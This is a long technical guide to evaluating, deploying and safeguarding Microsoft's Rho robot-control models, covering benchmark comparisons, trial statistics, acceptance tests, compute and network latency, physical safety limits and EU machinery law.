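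A workshop can test whether its corrections have taught the robot anything general by correcting it at only some of the positions where it often fails. It might choose ten such positions, correct the robot at five, and test it without human help at all ten, plus ten easy positions, before and after training. Improvement at the five uncorrected positions would go beyond what the Rho team has demonstrated, which is improvement at corrected positions. A drop at the easy positions would be a reason to go back to the old version.

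## Testing the robot and reading the results

A success rate depends on the test as much as on the model. After finetuning, π0.5 completed 90% of BusyBox tasks in one of Microsoft's September tests but packed a toolbox in only 20% of attempts in another. On a leaderboard that NVIDIA publishes, it succeeded in 142 of 420 trials, or 34%. Rankings also change: π0.5 was far ahead of GR00T N1.6 on that leaderboard, where N1.6 scored 10%, but the newer GR00T N1.7 scored slightly higher than π0.5 in Microsoft's tests on the FR3 Duo.

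### Familiar controls in new places

BusyBox tests what Fortier and colleagues call affordance generalization, the ability to operate an unfamiliar object because its parts resemble ones the robot has used before. For example, a person who has flipped one light switch can flip another in a different house. The six BusyBox modules snap together in a three-by-two grid. Rearranging them takes less than two minutes and produces what looks like a new object with the same controls.

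The team finetuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 on the 1,993 demonstrations, which all show the same layout, and then tested both models on three layouts:

- **Familiar:** the layout in the demonstrations.
- **Partly rearranged:** the buttons, wires and display are in new places, and the buttons are also upside down.
- **Fully rearranged:** the buttons, knob, sliders and switches are all in new places, and the wires module is upside down.

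Each model attempted 60 instructions on each layout, ten for each of six kinds of task. Both did fairly well on the familiar layout, clearly worse on the partly rearranged one and worst on the fully rearranged one. Both were worse at flipping the switches on the partly rearranged box, even though the switch module had not moved. Fortier and colleagues suspect that the change in neighbouring modules was responsible, since the wires now sat directly above the switches. On the fully rearranged box, GR00T failed every wire task. It often pulled out a wire, but always one of the wrong colour. Both models did best at moving the whole box, which hardly depends on where the modules are.

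When a module was in a new place, π0.5 often froze until time ran out. GR00T nearly always reached for the spot where the module had been in the demonstrations, even though the scene camera showed the new layout. GR00T seems to have memorised where to send the arms instead of learning to look for the button.

The size of the drop is clearest for π0, the forerunner of π0.5, which the team tested separately. On their project page, Fortier and colleagues report these success rates, in percent:

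| Layout | π0 before finetuning | π0 after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | 30 |
| First rearranged layout | 0 | 0 |
| Second rearranged layout | 0 | 0 |

On the familiar layout, the finetuned π0 turned the knob in 50% of attempts, pulled wires and pushed buttons in 40% each, moved sliders in 30% and flipped switches in 20%. It never inserted a wire. The listed tasks do not include moving the box, the task on which the newer models held up best, so the zeros may make π0 look slightly worse than it was compared with those models.

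A workshop with several versions of its power strips or control panels should therefore record demonstrations on more than one version and leave at least one out of the demonstrations for testing.

### What makes a physical trial fair

Lighting, wear and the operator's skill at resetting objects all change over a day, so testing one model in the morning and another in the afternoon could create a false difference between them. Both Microsoft teams dealt with this by using parallel A/B evaluation, which works as follows:

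1. Before the first trial, the team decides what counts as success and how long an attempt may last.
2. It chooses a starting state for the arms and objects.
3. One model attempts the task.
4. The operator resets everything to the same starting state, and the next model attempts the task. This continues until every model has had one attempt.
5. The team moves on to a new starting state.

Fortier and colleagues also used a script to choose at random which model went first each time. Bagaria and colleagues do not mention doing this, but they kept the cameras, controller settings and instructions the same for every model.

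In the Rho tests, an attempt succeeded only if the robot had completed every stage and everything was still in place when time ran out, such as a plug in its socket or a stack still standing. An attempt failed if the robot dropped a necessary object out of reach or triggered a safety stop. Nobody was allowed to help the robot. If a camera or network fault spoiled an attempt before the robot had properly begun, the team repeated it. The robot had 30 seconds for each task on the BusyBox and the FR3 Duo, 60 seconds for packing a toolbox and 90 seconds for tidying electronics.

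A robot's success rate can depend on whether the test checks the result at the end of an attempt or as soon as the robot reaches the goal. GR00T N1.6 often kept adjusting the BusyBox after finishing a task and sometimes undid its own work, which Fortier and colleagues counted as a failure. They also failed any attempt that left another control in a changed position, such as a knob the robot had knocked while moving a slider. The simulated benchmarks LIBERO and RoboEval end an attempt as soon as the robot reaches the goal, so a model that would later undo its work still scores a success. That rule is reasonable for a workshop with a sensor that stops the arms once the plug is in, but a workshop where the robot will keep running needs the check at the end.

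The BusyBox can make scoring less subjective, because its optional electronics broadcast the position of every control ten times a second. A person has to judge most other tasks. Neither team says it hid from the operator which model was running, so an operator who expected Rho to win could have reset a tray slightly more favourably or waited longer before pressing the stop button. This is easy to prevent if software picks the model and hides its name until scoring is over.

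Physical tests can also be repeatable across laboratories. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a low-cost benchmark that a newcomer rebuilt at a second location from written instructions. The team ran four models on both copies and averaged each model's success rate over two groups of tasks. Each model's averages at the two sites differed by at most three percentage points.

### Rho's scores on three robots

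Bagaria and colleagues compared Rho with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on all three of Rho's target robots. Every model trained on the same demonstrations of the task. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Test | Trials per model | Rho | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BusyBox on the YAM Box | 60 | 90.0 | 90.0 | Lower |
| Toolbox packing on the UR AI Trainer | 30 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Electronics cleanup on the UR AI Trainer | 30 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
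| Five tasks on the FR3 Duo | 150 | 80.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 |

The BusyBox test gave the models the most training data, about 2,000 demonstrations of short tasks. Rho tied with π0.5 and beat both GR00T and MolmoAct2, which the team added to this test because it had trained on 720 hours of recordings from a similar robot. Each trial started with different control settings and a different position and angle for the box. But Bagaria and colleagues do not mention rearranging the modules, so the 90% is best read as a score for a familiar layout and is not evidence that Rho has overcome the weakness that Fortier and colleagues found in February.

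The February and September scores are not directly comparable either. The February demonstrations came from a Microsoft dataset recorded on a Trossen Aloha robot, while the Rho team recorded new ones on the YAM Box for September.

On the UR AI Trainer, the models had only about 150 demonstrations for each task. To pack the toolbox, the robot has to lift a tray, fit it into the box without spilling anything, close the lid and fasten the latch. If the tray is slightly out of line, the lid won't close. In the electronics task, the robot puts two components, each about 4 centimetres long, into the only two empty compartments of a tray.

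Rho's success rate on the electronics task was 20 percentage points higher than π0.5's, but their average progress was almost the same, with Rho completing 82.5% of the stages and π0.5 completing 80.8%. These figures imply that failed attempts completed an average of 56% of the stages with Rho and 68% with π0.5. Rho more often had trouble picking up a component, while π0.5 tended to fail when placing one. The two models might save a similar amount of work in a workshop where a person checks every tray anyway, but the success rate matters more if nobody is there to finish the job.

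The five FR3 Duo tasks were inserting a plug, stacking and unstacking tumblers, and putting a corked test tube into a rack and taking it out again. Rho had the highest score on all five. Its lead over the better of the other two models was 33 points for stacking, 30 for racking the tube and 20 for the plug. All three models did worse at stacking than unstacking, and worse at racking than unracking, because putting things together requires closer alignment.

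Bagaria and colleagues suggest that many of Rho's failed attempts reached the later stages of alignment or placement. Their figures support this better for the tumblers than for the test tube. Rho stacked the tumblers in 21 of 30 attempts and completed 85.8% of the stages overall, so its nine failures completed about two of the four stages on average. It racked the tube in 19 of 30 attempts and completed 75.0% of the stages, so the 11 failures completed little more than one stage in four. Many of those attempts must have gone wrong early, perhaps when the robot was picking up the tube or its cork. A workshop with a similar task should check the grasp before recording more demonstrations of the insertion.

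### What thirty trials can establish

Rho packed the toolbox in 14 of 30 attempts, and π0.5 in 6 of 30. Both numbers would probably change if the team repeated the test. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. If a team ran the same test many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

With p for the observed rate, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96, the formulas are:

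centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For Rho, p = 14/30 = 0.467:

- centre = (0.467 + 0.064) / 1.128 = 0.470
- margin = 1.96 × √(0.0083 + 0.0011) / 1.128 = 0.168
- interval = 0.302 to 0.639, or about 30% to 64%

For π0.5, p = 6/30 = 0.2:

- centre = (0.2 + 0.064) / 1.128 = 0.234
- margin = 1.96 × √(0.0053 + 0.0011) / 1.128 = 0.139
- interval = 0.095 to 0.373, or about 10% to 37%

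A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), appears in many textbooks but fails near 0% and 100%. For a robot that succeeds in 30 of 30 attempts, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, as if failure were impossible, while the Wilson interval is 89% to 100%.

The toolbox intervals overlap between 30% and 37%, but the models could only be equally good if Rho was lucky and π0.5 unlucky in the same test. According to Fisher's exact test, equally good models would differ by eight or more successes, in either direction, about one time in 19. The toolbox result is therefore reasonable evidence that Rho is better at this task, but weak evidence of how much better. For the electronics task, equally good models would show a gap as large as Rho's 18 successes to π0.5's 12 about one time in five, so that lead could easily be luck. Rho's lead over GR00T, which succeeded only four times, is almost certainly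 not luck.

These calculations ignore the fact that both models started from the same states. Taking this into account can change the answer a great deal, because only the states where one model succeeded and the other failed help show which is better. Suppose Rho packed the toolbox from all six states where π0.5 did, and from eight more. Equally good models would produce a split at least as lopsided as eight to nil about one time in 128. But if the two models never succeeded from the same state, the split would be 14 to 6, and equally good models would produce one at least that lopsided about one time in nine. Bagaria and colleagues published the totals but not the paired results, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to what happened. Anyone running a similar test should keep the result of every trial.

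The FR3 Duo results are much more certain. Rho succeeded in 120 of 150 attempts and GR00T in 75 of 150, which gives intervals of 73% to 86% and 42% to 58% for their success rates. These intervals cover only the five tasks tested and are little guide to performance on others. On the BusyBox, Rho and π0.5 each succeeded in 54 of 60 trials, which gives both an interval of 80% to 95%. Either model could still be about ten points better than the other.

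Rho also led on all seven tasks on the UR AI Trainer and FR3 Duo, which counts in its favour. The stacking and racking tasks share a finetuned model with their reverse versions, so the seven tasks involve five finetuned Rho models. If three models were equally good, the chance of a particular one leading in all five of five independent tests would be about 1 in 243. The tests weren't completely independent, but luck is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

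None of these intervals covers luck in training, and the team describes only one finetuned model per task in these comparisons.

### A comparison of whole recipes

Before finetuning, each Rho version had gone through midtraining on the robot used in the test. The rival models started from their own pretrained checkpoints. π0.5 and MolmoAct2 had trained on related two-armed robots, but no rival model had an equivalent stage with hundreds of hours of data from the test setup.

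The comparison is fair for an owner of an FR3 Duo with 150 demonstrations who is deciding which model to download. It doesn't show whether Rho's architecture is better than π0.5's, because the tests compare architecture, data and training together.

The plug task suggests that midtraining could account for much of Rho's lead. Rho inserted the plug in 18 of 30 attempts without midtraining and 26 of 30 with it. In the comparison with other models, the better rival was 20 percentage points behind Rho. If Rho's score there was also 26 of 30, the rival succeeded 20 times, slightly more often than Rho without midtraining. The BusyBox tie also fits this explanation, because midtraining helps less when there are plenty of demonstrations.

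The obvious check would be to midtrain π0.5 on the same recordings and run the tests again. Outsiders can't do this because the recordings of Rho's target robots are private. But they can finetune the released Rho-base on the FR3 Duo and compare it with the rival models, which would show how Rho performs without midtraining.

The training settings may also have favoured Rho. On the FR3 Duo, all three models trained for the same number of updates with the same batch size. The same settings may not suit every model equally well, and a team generally knows its own model best. On the YAM Box, the team used the settings that the rivals' developers recommend, and this was the test in which π0.5 tied.

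### Reading the simulated scores

Without robot-specific midtraining, Rho-base averaged a 73.4% success rate on RoboEval, 6.3 percentage points higher than π0.5. The table shows success rates in percent, from 300 trials per model on each task.

| Task | Rho-base | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a cube between hands | 80 | 79 | 86 | 64 |
| Lift a pot | 71 | 72 | 57 | 67 |
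| Lift a tray | 99 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Close the flaps of a box | 50 | 53 | 28 | 44 |
| Pick up a book | 85 | 72 | 69 | 63 |
| Turn two valves | 69 | 57 | 60 | 59 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 77 | 61 | 42 | 37 |
| Stack two blocks | 55 | 43 | 47 | 56 |

Nearly all of Rho's advantage over π0.5 comes from the last four tasks. Bagaria and colleagues describe Rho as matching the best rival on the five tasks it did not win. That is fair for four of them but a little generous for passing the cube, where MolmoAct2 led by six points. If the two models were equally good at that task, a gap that large would occur only about one time in 20.

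With 2,400 trials per model, random variation between trials is unlikely to explain Rho's overall lead. A more serious concern is that the team used the same eight tasks to choose the shape of Rho's action expert and its learning rate, so some of those choices may suit RoboEval better than other work. Rho and MolmoAct2 also trained on eight noise samples for each example, while π0.5 and GR00T used one, as their own software does.

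RoboEval records how the robot moves as well as whether it succeeds. Rho's grippers took the shortest paths on average, but π0.5 bumped into its surroundings slightly less often, and MolmoAct2 had fewer slips and fewer collisions between the robot's own parts. When a robot handles fragile goods, these measures could matter more than a few points of success rate.

The LIBERO scores are even less useful for choosing between models. Rho averaged 97.9%, MolmoAct2 97.2%, π0.5 96.9% and GR00T N1.7 96.5%. Rho's score includes the extra correction by a scripted expert, and the other scores come from their developers' own publications, where training and testing may have differed. Almost all of Rho's lead comes from the ten longest tasks, on which it scored 95.9% and the next-best model 93.2%.

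A high LIBERO score is also weak evidence of how a model will perform when the scene changes. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) cites a variant of the benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, in which success nearly collapsed when objects were in new positions. It also points out that such tests are flawed because moving an object can make a task impossible, so its own experiments keep only the positions from which a separate model succeeded. A low LIBERO score would be a reason to suspect a problem with a model, but the difference between 97% and 98% is not a good reason to prefer one model to another.

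### Commands in other words

Bagaria and colleagues state that they have not systematically tested how well Rho follows varied instructions, or how much the phrasing matters. In the BusyBox tests, Rho had to distinguish between commands such as flipping the bottom switch on and flipping it off, but these commands resemble the ones in its demonstrations. The 90% score therefore doesn't show that Rho would respond correctly to a differently worded command, such as "yank the crimson cable".

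Tests that reword commands can mislead, too. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* notes that LIBERO-Plus found that changes in language generally had little effect on models. The models may understand many phrasings, or they may mostly ignore the words and infer the task from the picture, which is easy if each scene has only one likely task. A better test keeps the scene the same and changes the task in the command. For example, if two sockets are free, the robot should use the top or bottom one as instructed. An operator should record whether the robot chose the right socket separately from whether the plug went in, because a robot can understand a command and still fail to carry it out.

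The team claims that Rho is the strongest model only against the rivals, and under the training budgets and testing methods, in the report. It does not claim that the results will carry over to other robots, places or tasks. All the Rho scores in these comparisons come from the team that built it. The team's physical tests followed sensible rules, but an independent test would be stronger evidence. The open weights, released testing code and printable BusyBox make such a test fairly easy to set up, and it should include the rearranged layouts.

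### An acceptance test for one task

A workshop only needs to know whether its own robot is good enough at its own task, not which model is best in general. For example, it might require the robot to insert an adapter within 30 seconds, from anywhere in a marked area, in more than 80% of attempts.

The number of trials determines how convincing a pass is and how likely a good robot is to fail by bad luck. The table shows how many successes are needed to put the lower end of the Wilson interval above 80%, and how often a robot with a true success rate of 90% would reach that number.

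| Trials | Successes needed | Chance that a 90% robot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29 | 18% |
| 60 | 55 | 44% |
| 100 | 88 | 80% |

Thirty trials are enough to identify a bad robot, but a good one will usually fail the test too. Sixty work well if the robot is much better than required, since one with a true success rate of 95% would pass 92% of the time. If the robot is likely to be only moderately better, the workshop should plan for 100 trials.

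1. **Write down the rules.** Specify the time limit, the command and what the table must look like at the end. Count any human help, damage or safety stop caused by the robot's behaviour as a failure.
2. **Choose the starting positions with a script.** Use a different one for each trial and cover the whole area, including the edges. Leave out positions used for corrections. Steer the arms by hand to confirm that the task is possible from any doubtful position, and do this before the test so that nobody can excuse a failure afterwards.
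3. **Freeze everything.** Use one saved version of the model, and don't adjust the cameras or controller between trials.
4. **Spread the trials out.** Run them over at least two days, with different lighting and, if possible, different operators. If the plugs come from several manufacturers, mix them.
5. **Keep a full record.** For each trial, note the starting position, the stage reached and the reason for any failure. Repeat a trial only if a fault unrelated to the model spoiled it before the robot had properly started, and record that too.
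6. **Stop only as planned.** The workshop can end a 60-trial test at the sixth failure, because 55 successes are then out of reach. It should not stop early because of a good run, or add trials after a narrow miss, since both make it easier for a poor robot to pass.

A workshop choosing between two models should use parallel A/B evaluation and compare the positions where only one succeeded.

Trials can miss rare accidents. If the robot gets through 60 trials without breaking a socket, the true breakage rate could still be as high as 6%, or one socket in every 17 attempts. The workshop therefore also needs force and speed limits that work even when the model makes a mistake.

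## Obtaining and running the model safely

Anyone can download Rho, but a company that wants Rho-alpha has to apply to Microsoft. Running either model requires a computer fast enough to keep up with the robot's arms, and safeguards that still work when the model is wrong.

### Getting Rho-alpha

Microsoft Research set up its Research Early Access Program for robot manufacturers, end users and integrators (firms that build robots into working installations). An organisation starts by registering its interest in evaluating Rho-alpha on its own robots and tasks. The announcement gives no price, admission criteria or terms of use. Bagaria and colleagues name only one participant, Teradyne Robotics, which gave them technical support for their experiments on the UR AI Trainer. Teradyne acted as a partner, so its involvement gives little idea of what an ordinary customer would receive.

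It is unclear whether customers can run Rho-alpha through Foundry. In January and February, Microsoft promised this only for a later date. By July, Microsoft had added a "Try on Microsoft Foundry" link to the product page, which still described Rho-alpha as an "early-access research model". Microsoft also included it in a list of Foundry Labs experiments "available to you today", but that list contains research methods and sample code too, so being listed doesn't mean customers can deploy the model. Before relying on Foundry, a buyer should check that its catalogue lists Rho-alpha with a version number, a price and a way to deploy it.

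### Getting Rho

Microsoft has released most of what a workshop needs to use Rho:

- **Weights:** Rho-base and the three robot-specific versions, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.
- **Code:** software on GitHub for finetuning the models, training them on corrections and testing them.
- **Data:** the BusyBox demonstrations recorded on the YAM Box, also on Hugging Face.

The release does not include the private recordings used for pretraining and midtraining, so a workshop can adapt Rho but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

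"Open weights" means that people can download the model, but not necessarily that they may use it for any purpose. Bagaria and colleagues intend the release for research and practical industrial use, but they name no licence in the release section of their report. They urge users to deploy the model responsibly, which is advice rather than a licence condition. A company should read the licences published with the weights, the code and the dataset, since all three can differ, to find out whether it may use the model commercially, whether it may give a finetuned copy to a customer, and whether any uses are prohibited.

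### How much memory Rho needs

Rho has 5.22 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, so the weights take up 10.44 GB. The software also needs memory for the images and intermediate results. A graphics card with 12 GB might just be enough, but one with 16 or 24 GB would be safer.

It should be possible to run Rho in much less. The action expert uses Phi-Phy's output after block 14, so the last 18 blocks take up memory without affecting the movements. Their size follows from the dimensions that Bagaria and colleagues published, assuming a common design with three matrices in the second part of each block:

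- attention: 4 × 3,072² = 37.7 million parameters
- the rest of the block: 3 × 3,072 × 8,192 = 75.5 million
- 18 blocks: 18 × 113.2 million = 2.04 billion, or about 4.1 GB

Removing the layer that picks output words would save another 0.6 GB, leaving about 5.7 GB. Bagaria and colleagues report that GR00T N1 similarly discards the layers above the one it uses, and that a small model called SmolVLA keeps only the first half of its vision-language model. They do not describe a trimmed version of Rho, so anyone who makes one should check that it produces the same movements as the original from the same starting noise. A trimmed model also couldn't answer questions about images, so it would be no use for midtraining.

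Finetuning needs far more memory than running the model. For each of the 4.91 billion parameters that change, the usual training software stores the parameter, its latest gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and two running averages. At two bytes each, these four values take up about 39 GB, and storing the averages at four bytes each raises the total to 59 GB, before counting any images. A workshop could rent a large processor for finetuning and run the finished model on a much cheaper card.

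### How fast the computer must be

With the pretraining settings, Rho predicts up to 50 movements and the robot carries out 25 before switching to a new plan. At 30 movements a second, the computer has about 0.83 seconds (25 ÷ 30) to process the pictures and run the action expert ten times.

The same setting does not suit the UR AI Trainer. Its one-second chunk contains only 18 real movements and the rest is padding, so the robot must get a new plan before the eighteenth movement. Carrying out 15 movements would give the same 0.83 seconds. A robot using a latent policy trained on corrections has less time, because its chunks contain only 16 movements, which last 0.53 seconds at 30 movements a second.

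Bagaria and colleagues do not report how long Rho takes to produce a plan, but tests of its rivals suggest that it should be fast enough. *rMuscle* (2026) describes a way to speed up VLAs by reusing stored results, and compares it with the fastest existing software that leaves the model's calculations unchanged. The published speeds and speed-ups imply that, with the existing software, π0.5 needs about 106 milliseconds per plan on a Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for use on board robots, and about 46 on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card. With *rMuscle*, these times fall to 75 and 36 milliseconds. Even if Rho took three times as long as the slowest of these, it would produce a plan in about a third of a second.

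Having the robot carry out more of each plan could give a slow computer more time, but this soon becomes risky. *vla.cpp* (2026), which presents software for running VLAs on many kinds of computer, reports a test in which a robot that carried out 16 movements per plan succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. With 50 movements per plan, it succeeded in only 19 attempts because it spent too long acting on an old picture.

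A delay does less harm if the scene stays still. *vla.cpp* also reports a test in which GR00T N1.7 controlled ALOHA, a two-armed setup, with artificial delays of up to two seconds before each plan arrived. The model succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts at every delay. Ten attempts are too few to detect a small drop in the success rate, and the result is weak evidence about tasks where objects move while the robot waits, such as picking parts off a conveyor belt.

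### Planning while the arms move

The simplest control program takes a picture, waits for a plan while the arms stand still, carries out the plan and starts again. If planning takes 0.1 seconds and each plan lasts 0.83 seconds, the arms are idle for about 11% of the time. If planning takes half a second, that rises to 38%, or more than 11 seconds of a 30-second attempt. Machine Design's *MIT-Developed VLA Framework Cuts Robot Execution Latency by 11 Times* attributes the sluggishness of many VLAs to this stop-and-go cycle. It covers VLASH, a system that lets VLAs play ping-pong.

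The alternative is asynchronous planning, in which the computer works on the next plan while the arms carry out the current one. If a robot makes 30 movements a second and planning takes 0.2 seconds, the arms make six movements before the new plan is ready. The software skips the first six movements of the new plan and starts with the seventh.

This can cause a jolt. If the old plan moves the plug round the right of a lamp and the new one moves it round the left, switching between them will send the gripper sideways into the lamp. Bagaria and colleagues say that Rho can be combined with real-time chunking, a method published in 2025 to prevent such jolts. Like filling in a missing part of a picture, the method treats the six movements the robot is about to make anyway as fixed, then guides the flow-matching steps so that the rest of the new plan continues smoothly from them. The old plan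 has less influence on later movements, so the robot can still respond to changes.

Rho's movement targets are relative to the gripper's position when the camera took the picture, so this software also has to save that position with the picture. If the gripper has since moved 2 centimetres forward and the software measures from its new position, every target will be 2 centimetres too far forward.

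The Rho report mentions real-time chunking in one sentence and contains no test of it. A workshop with a slow task and a fast computer could reasonably start with the stop-and-go program, which is easier to implement correctly.

### Running the model away from the robot

The computer can be on the robot, beside the table, elsewhere in the building (often called the edge) or in a distant data centre. *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics* (Ananthanarayanan, Balkwill, Foukas and colleagues, September 2026) presents Microsoft Research's case for moving computation off the robot and lists better task success and efficiency among the benefits. Ananthanarayanan and Foukas had worked with Kolobov on an earlier study of the same question.

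*Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) measured the computing needs of robots that drive around and handle objects, using processors on the robot, at the edge and in the cloud. A Jetson Orin with 32 GB of memory could not hold all the models such a robot needs. Larger onboard processors could, but they drained the battery several hours faster. Moving the work off the robot solved these problems, but network delay made the robots less accurate, and sending everything to the cloud without adapting the system took an impractical amount of bandwidth.

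*ORICF* (Meseguer Valenzuela and Bartolín Arnau, 2026) reports a similar benefit for a mobile robot that answers spoken questions about the people it sees. Using a nearby computer cut the robot's own computing load by up to 83% and its estimated energy use by 66%. That robot did not have to control an arm, so a late answer was only inconvenient.

The argument about memory and batteries is weaker for Rho's target robots, which are stationary. They can run on mains power and do not need the extra models for navigating a building. Rho alone would fit on the Jetson Orin that was too small in the study by Pohland and colleagues.

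For a stationary robot, the main reason to use another computer is speed. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) reports that the same model's speed can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the processor, its location and the network. Moving the work to a faster processor helps only if it saves more time than the network adds. In the π0.5 example, the RTX 4090 is 60 milliseconds faster than the Jetson Thor, so the network must add less than that. A cable within a building should easily stay below this limit. In a test of SmolVLA on a real UR10e arm, *vla.cpp* reports a network delay of about 161 milliseconds for two of the computers used. With a delay like that, the onboard Jetson would be faster.

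Rho's bandwidth use is also easy to reduce, because the robot only has to send pictures when it needs a new plan, and it can shrink them first. Three 256 × 256 pixel colour views take up 3 × 256 × 256 × 3 bytes, or about 0.59 MB.

| What the robot sends, without compression | Data rate |
|---|---|
| Three small views every 0.83 seconds | 5.7 megabits per second |
| Three small views, 30 times a second | 142 megabits per second |
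| Three views of 1,280 by 720 pixels, 30 times a second | 2,000 megabits per second |

The first would work on an ordinary office network, while the last would overload a standard gigabit connection. The returned plan is only about 3 KB.

Several robots can share a server, but they may have to queue. If a plan takes 46 milliseconds, one processor could in theory serve 18 robots that each need a plan every 0.83 seconds. If all 18 requests arrived at once, the last robot would wait 0.83 seconds for its plan. Pohland and colleagues found that competition between robots increased delays, and they recommend limiting how many robots a server accepts or reserving capacity for urgent work.

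A connection that fails in the middle of a movement is harder to handle. Suppose the FR3 Duo requests a new plan after its tenth movement and is due to switch to it after the twenty-fifth. The new plan has half a second to arrive. If it is late, the robot can continue for another 0.17 seconds using the last five movements of its one-second chunk. After that it has no valid movements left and must stop. The software that stops it has to run on the robot's side of the network, because a server cannot send a stop command over a broken connection.

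A workshop with one pair of arms would probably do best with a computer beside the table, connected by cable. This setup avoids the delay and outages of a distant data centre and keeps pictures of the workshop in the building. Shared servers make more sense for a company with many robots, or with battery-powered ones. In either case, unplugging the network cable during a harmless movement is a worthwhile test of how the arms respond to a lost connection.

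### Safeguards and their gaps

During the Rho team's physical trials, an operator always stayed within reach of the emergency stop. The robot's control software also enforced several limits, regardless of the model's commands. The gaps in the last column follow from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Lets a person halt the arms | Anything that happens before the person reacts |
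| Joint and workspace limits | Keep the arms within set positions | A harmful movement inside those positions |
| Action and gripper limits | Restrict the commands sent to the arms and grippers | A permitted command at the wrong moment |
| Communication watchdog | Stops the arms if commands cease | Wrong commands that arrive on time |
| Limits on the latent policy's output | Keep the starting noise in a normal range | A normal movement that is wrong for the scene |
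| Supervised updates | Let a person take over while the robot gathers corrections | Faults in situations that don't come up |
| Tests before redeployment | Keep a version that fails from going into use | Accidents too rare to appear in the tests |

The most important gap is that a movement can be wrong and still be within every limit. For example, a person might reach into the toolbox while the robot is closing the lid. The arm may be in an allowed position, moving at an allowed speed and receiving commands on time, but the joint limits don't account for where the person's hand is.

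Impedance control makes contact gentler, but contact can still be unsafe. The force grows with the distance between the gripper and its target. If the arm's stiffness is set to 500 newtons per metre and the target is 10 centimetres beyond an obstacle, the arm will push with 500 × 0.1 = 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram object. Workspace limits may not prevent this, because the obstacle and the target could both be inside the permitted area. Limiting how far the target can get ahead of the gripper would cap the force. The YAM Box does not use impedance control, so it needs its own force check.

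The watchdog also can't detect a frozen camera. Rho will keep producing plans from the last picture, so the watchdog will still receive a steady stream of commands. A workshop can guard against this by timestamping every picture and stopping the arms if the newest one is more than, say, a fifth of a second older than it should be.

Stopping the arm can also cause harm. An arm that halts while holding a tray over the table should keep its grip, but an arm that has trapped someone's hand should let go. The workshop has to decide what the arm should do when it stops at each stage of its task, and make sure people can free a trapped hand without restarting the model.

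Training on corrections adds a further risk, because it can change the robot's behavior in situations the corrections weren't meant to affect. Bagaria and colleagues therefore recommend that people supervise online updates and that each new version pass a test before use. A sensible order is to save the old version, run the new one slowly with nobody within the robot's reach, and then repeat the full acceptance test. A log of which version was running, and when, will help with any later accident investigation.

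All these safeguards come from a laboratory where a trained person watched every attempt. They are a good starting point for similar work, but the Rho team has not tested unattended operation, and an emergency stop needs someone there to press it.

### Standards and EU law

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the objects and the space around the arms. A UR5e that meets Part 1 therefore doesn't make a workshop's plug-inserting station safe, and whoever builds the station has to assess the risks of the whole arrangement.

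With a model like Rho, a new task can change the risks even if the arms stay the same. The YAM Box recordings include cutting with scissors. If a workshop finetunes its robot to do the same, the sharp tool adds a hazard that was absent when the robot only handled plugs, and the old risk assessment no longer applies.

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change after installation. Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and learning must not alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard.

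The regulation is strictest when machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arms. If that function can evolve by itself, an independent body must help assess it. A company can avoid this requirement by using Rho only to control the arms' movements and relying on conventional equipment for protection, such as a fence, a light curtain that stops the arms when someone reaches through it, or a safety-rated speed limit.

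Changing a machine after installation can also transfer legal responsibility. Under the regulation, a substantial modification is a change made "by physical or digital means" that the manufacturer did not plan for, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machinery. Fifteen corrections that help a robot line up a plug would probably not qualify if the robot still moved at the same speed and in the same area. Teaching the robot to use scissors might qualify if it then needed a new guard.

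The easiest way to handle a model that keeps changing is to assess the worst movement the controller permits, rather than the movements the current version usually makes. If the station is safe even when the arms move anywhere within their limits at the maximum permitted speed and force, a new version of the model cannot make it unsafe. The workshop would then need to revisit the risk assessment only if it changes the limits, the tools, the objects or people's access to the arms.

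## Choosing between Microsoft's model and its rivals

A workshop that can run Rho safely might still do better with another company's model. Rho led π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in comparisons by Bagaria and colleagues, but Physical Intelligence has since opened a hosted service, in October 2026, and Nvidia and Google announced new robot models that November. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence of how Rho performs against the newest alternatives.

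### Microsoft's earlier robot models

Microsoft introduced Rho-alpha as its first robotics model derived from Phi. It would have been wrong to call it Microsoft's first robotics model of any kind, because the company's researchers had worked on at least four others:

- **PLEX (2023)** learned from a small number of robot recordings together with a larger collection of videos that contained no robot commands.
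- **CogACT (2024)** attached a separate movement network to a vision-language model, the same basic division of labour as in Rho.
- **Magma (2025)** was a single model for operating software on a screen and for controlling a robot arm.
- **TwinVLA (2025)** joined two copies of a one-armed model to control two arms, which reduced the need for two-armed recordings.

Kolobov worked on PLEX and TwinVLA, and Reuben Tan of the Rho team worked on Magma.

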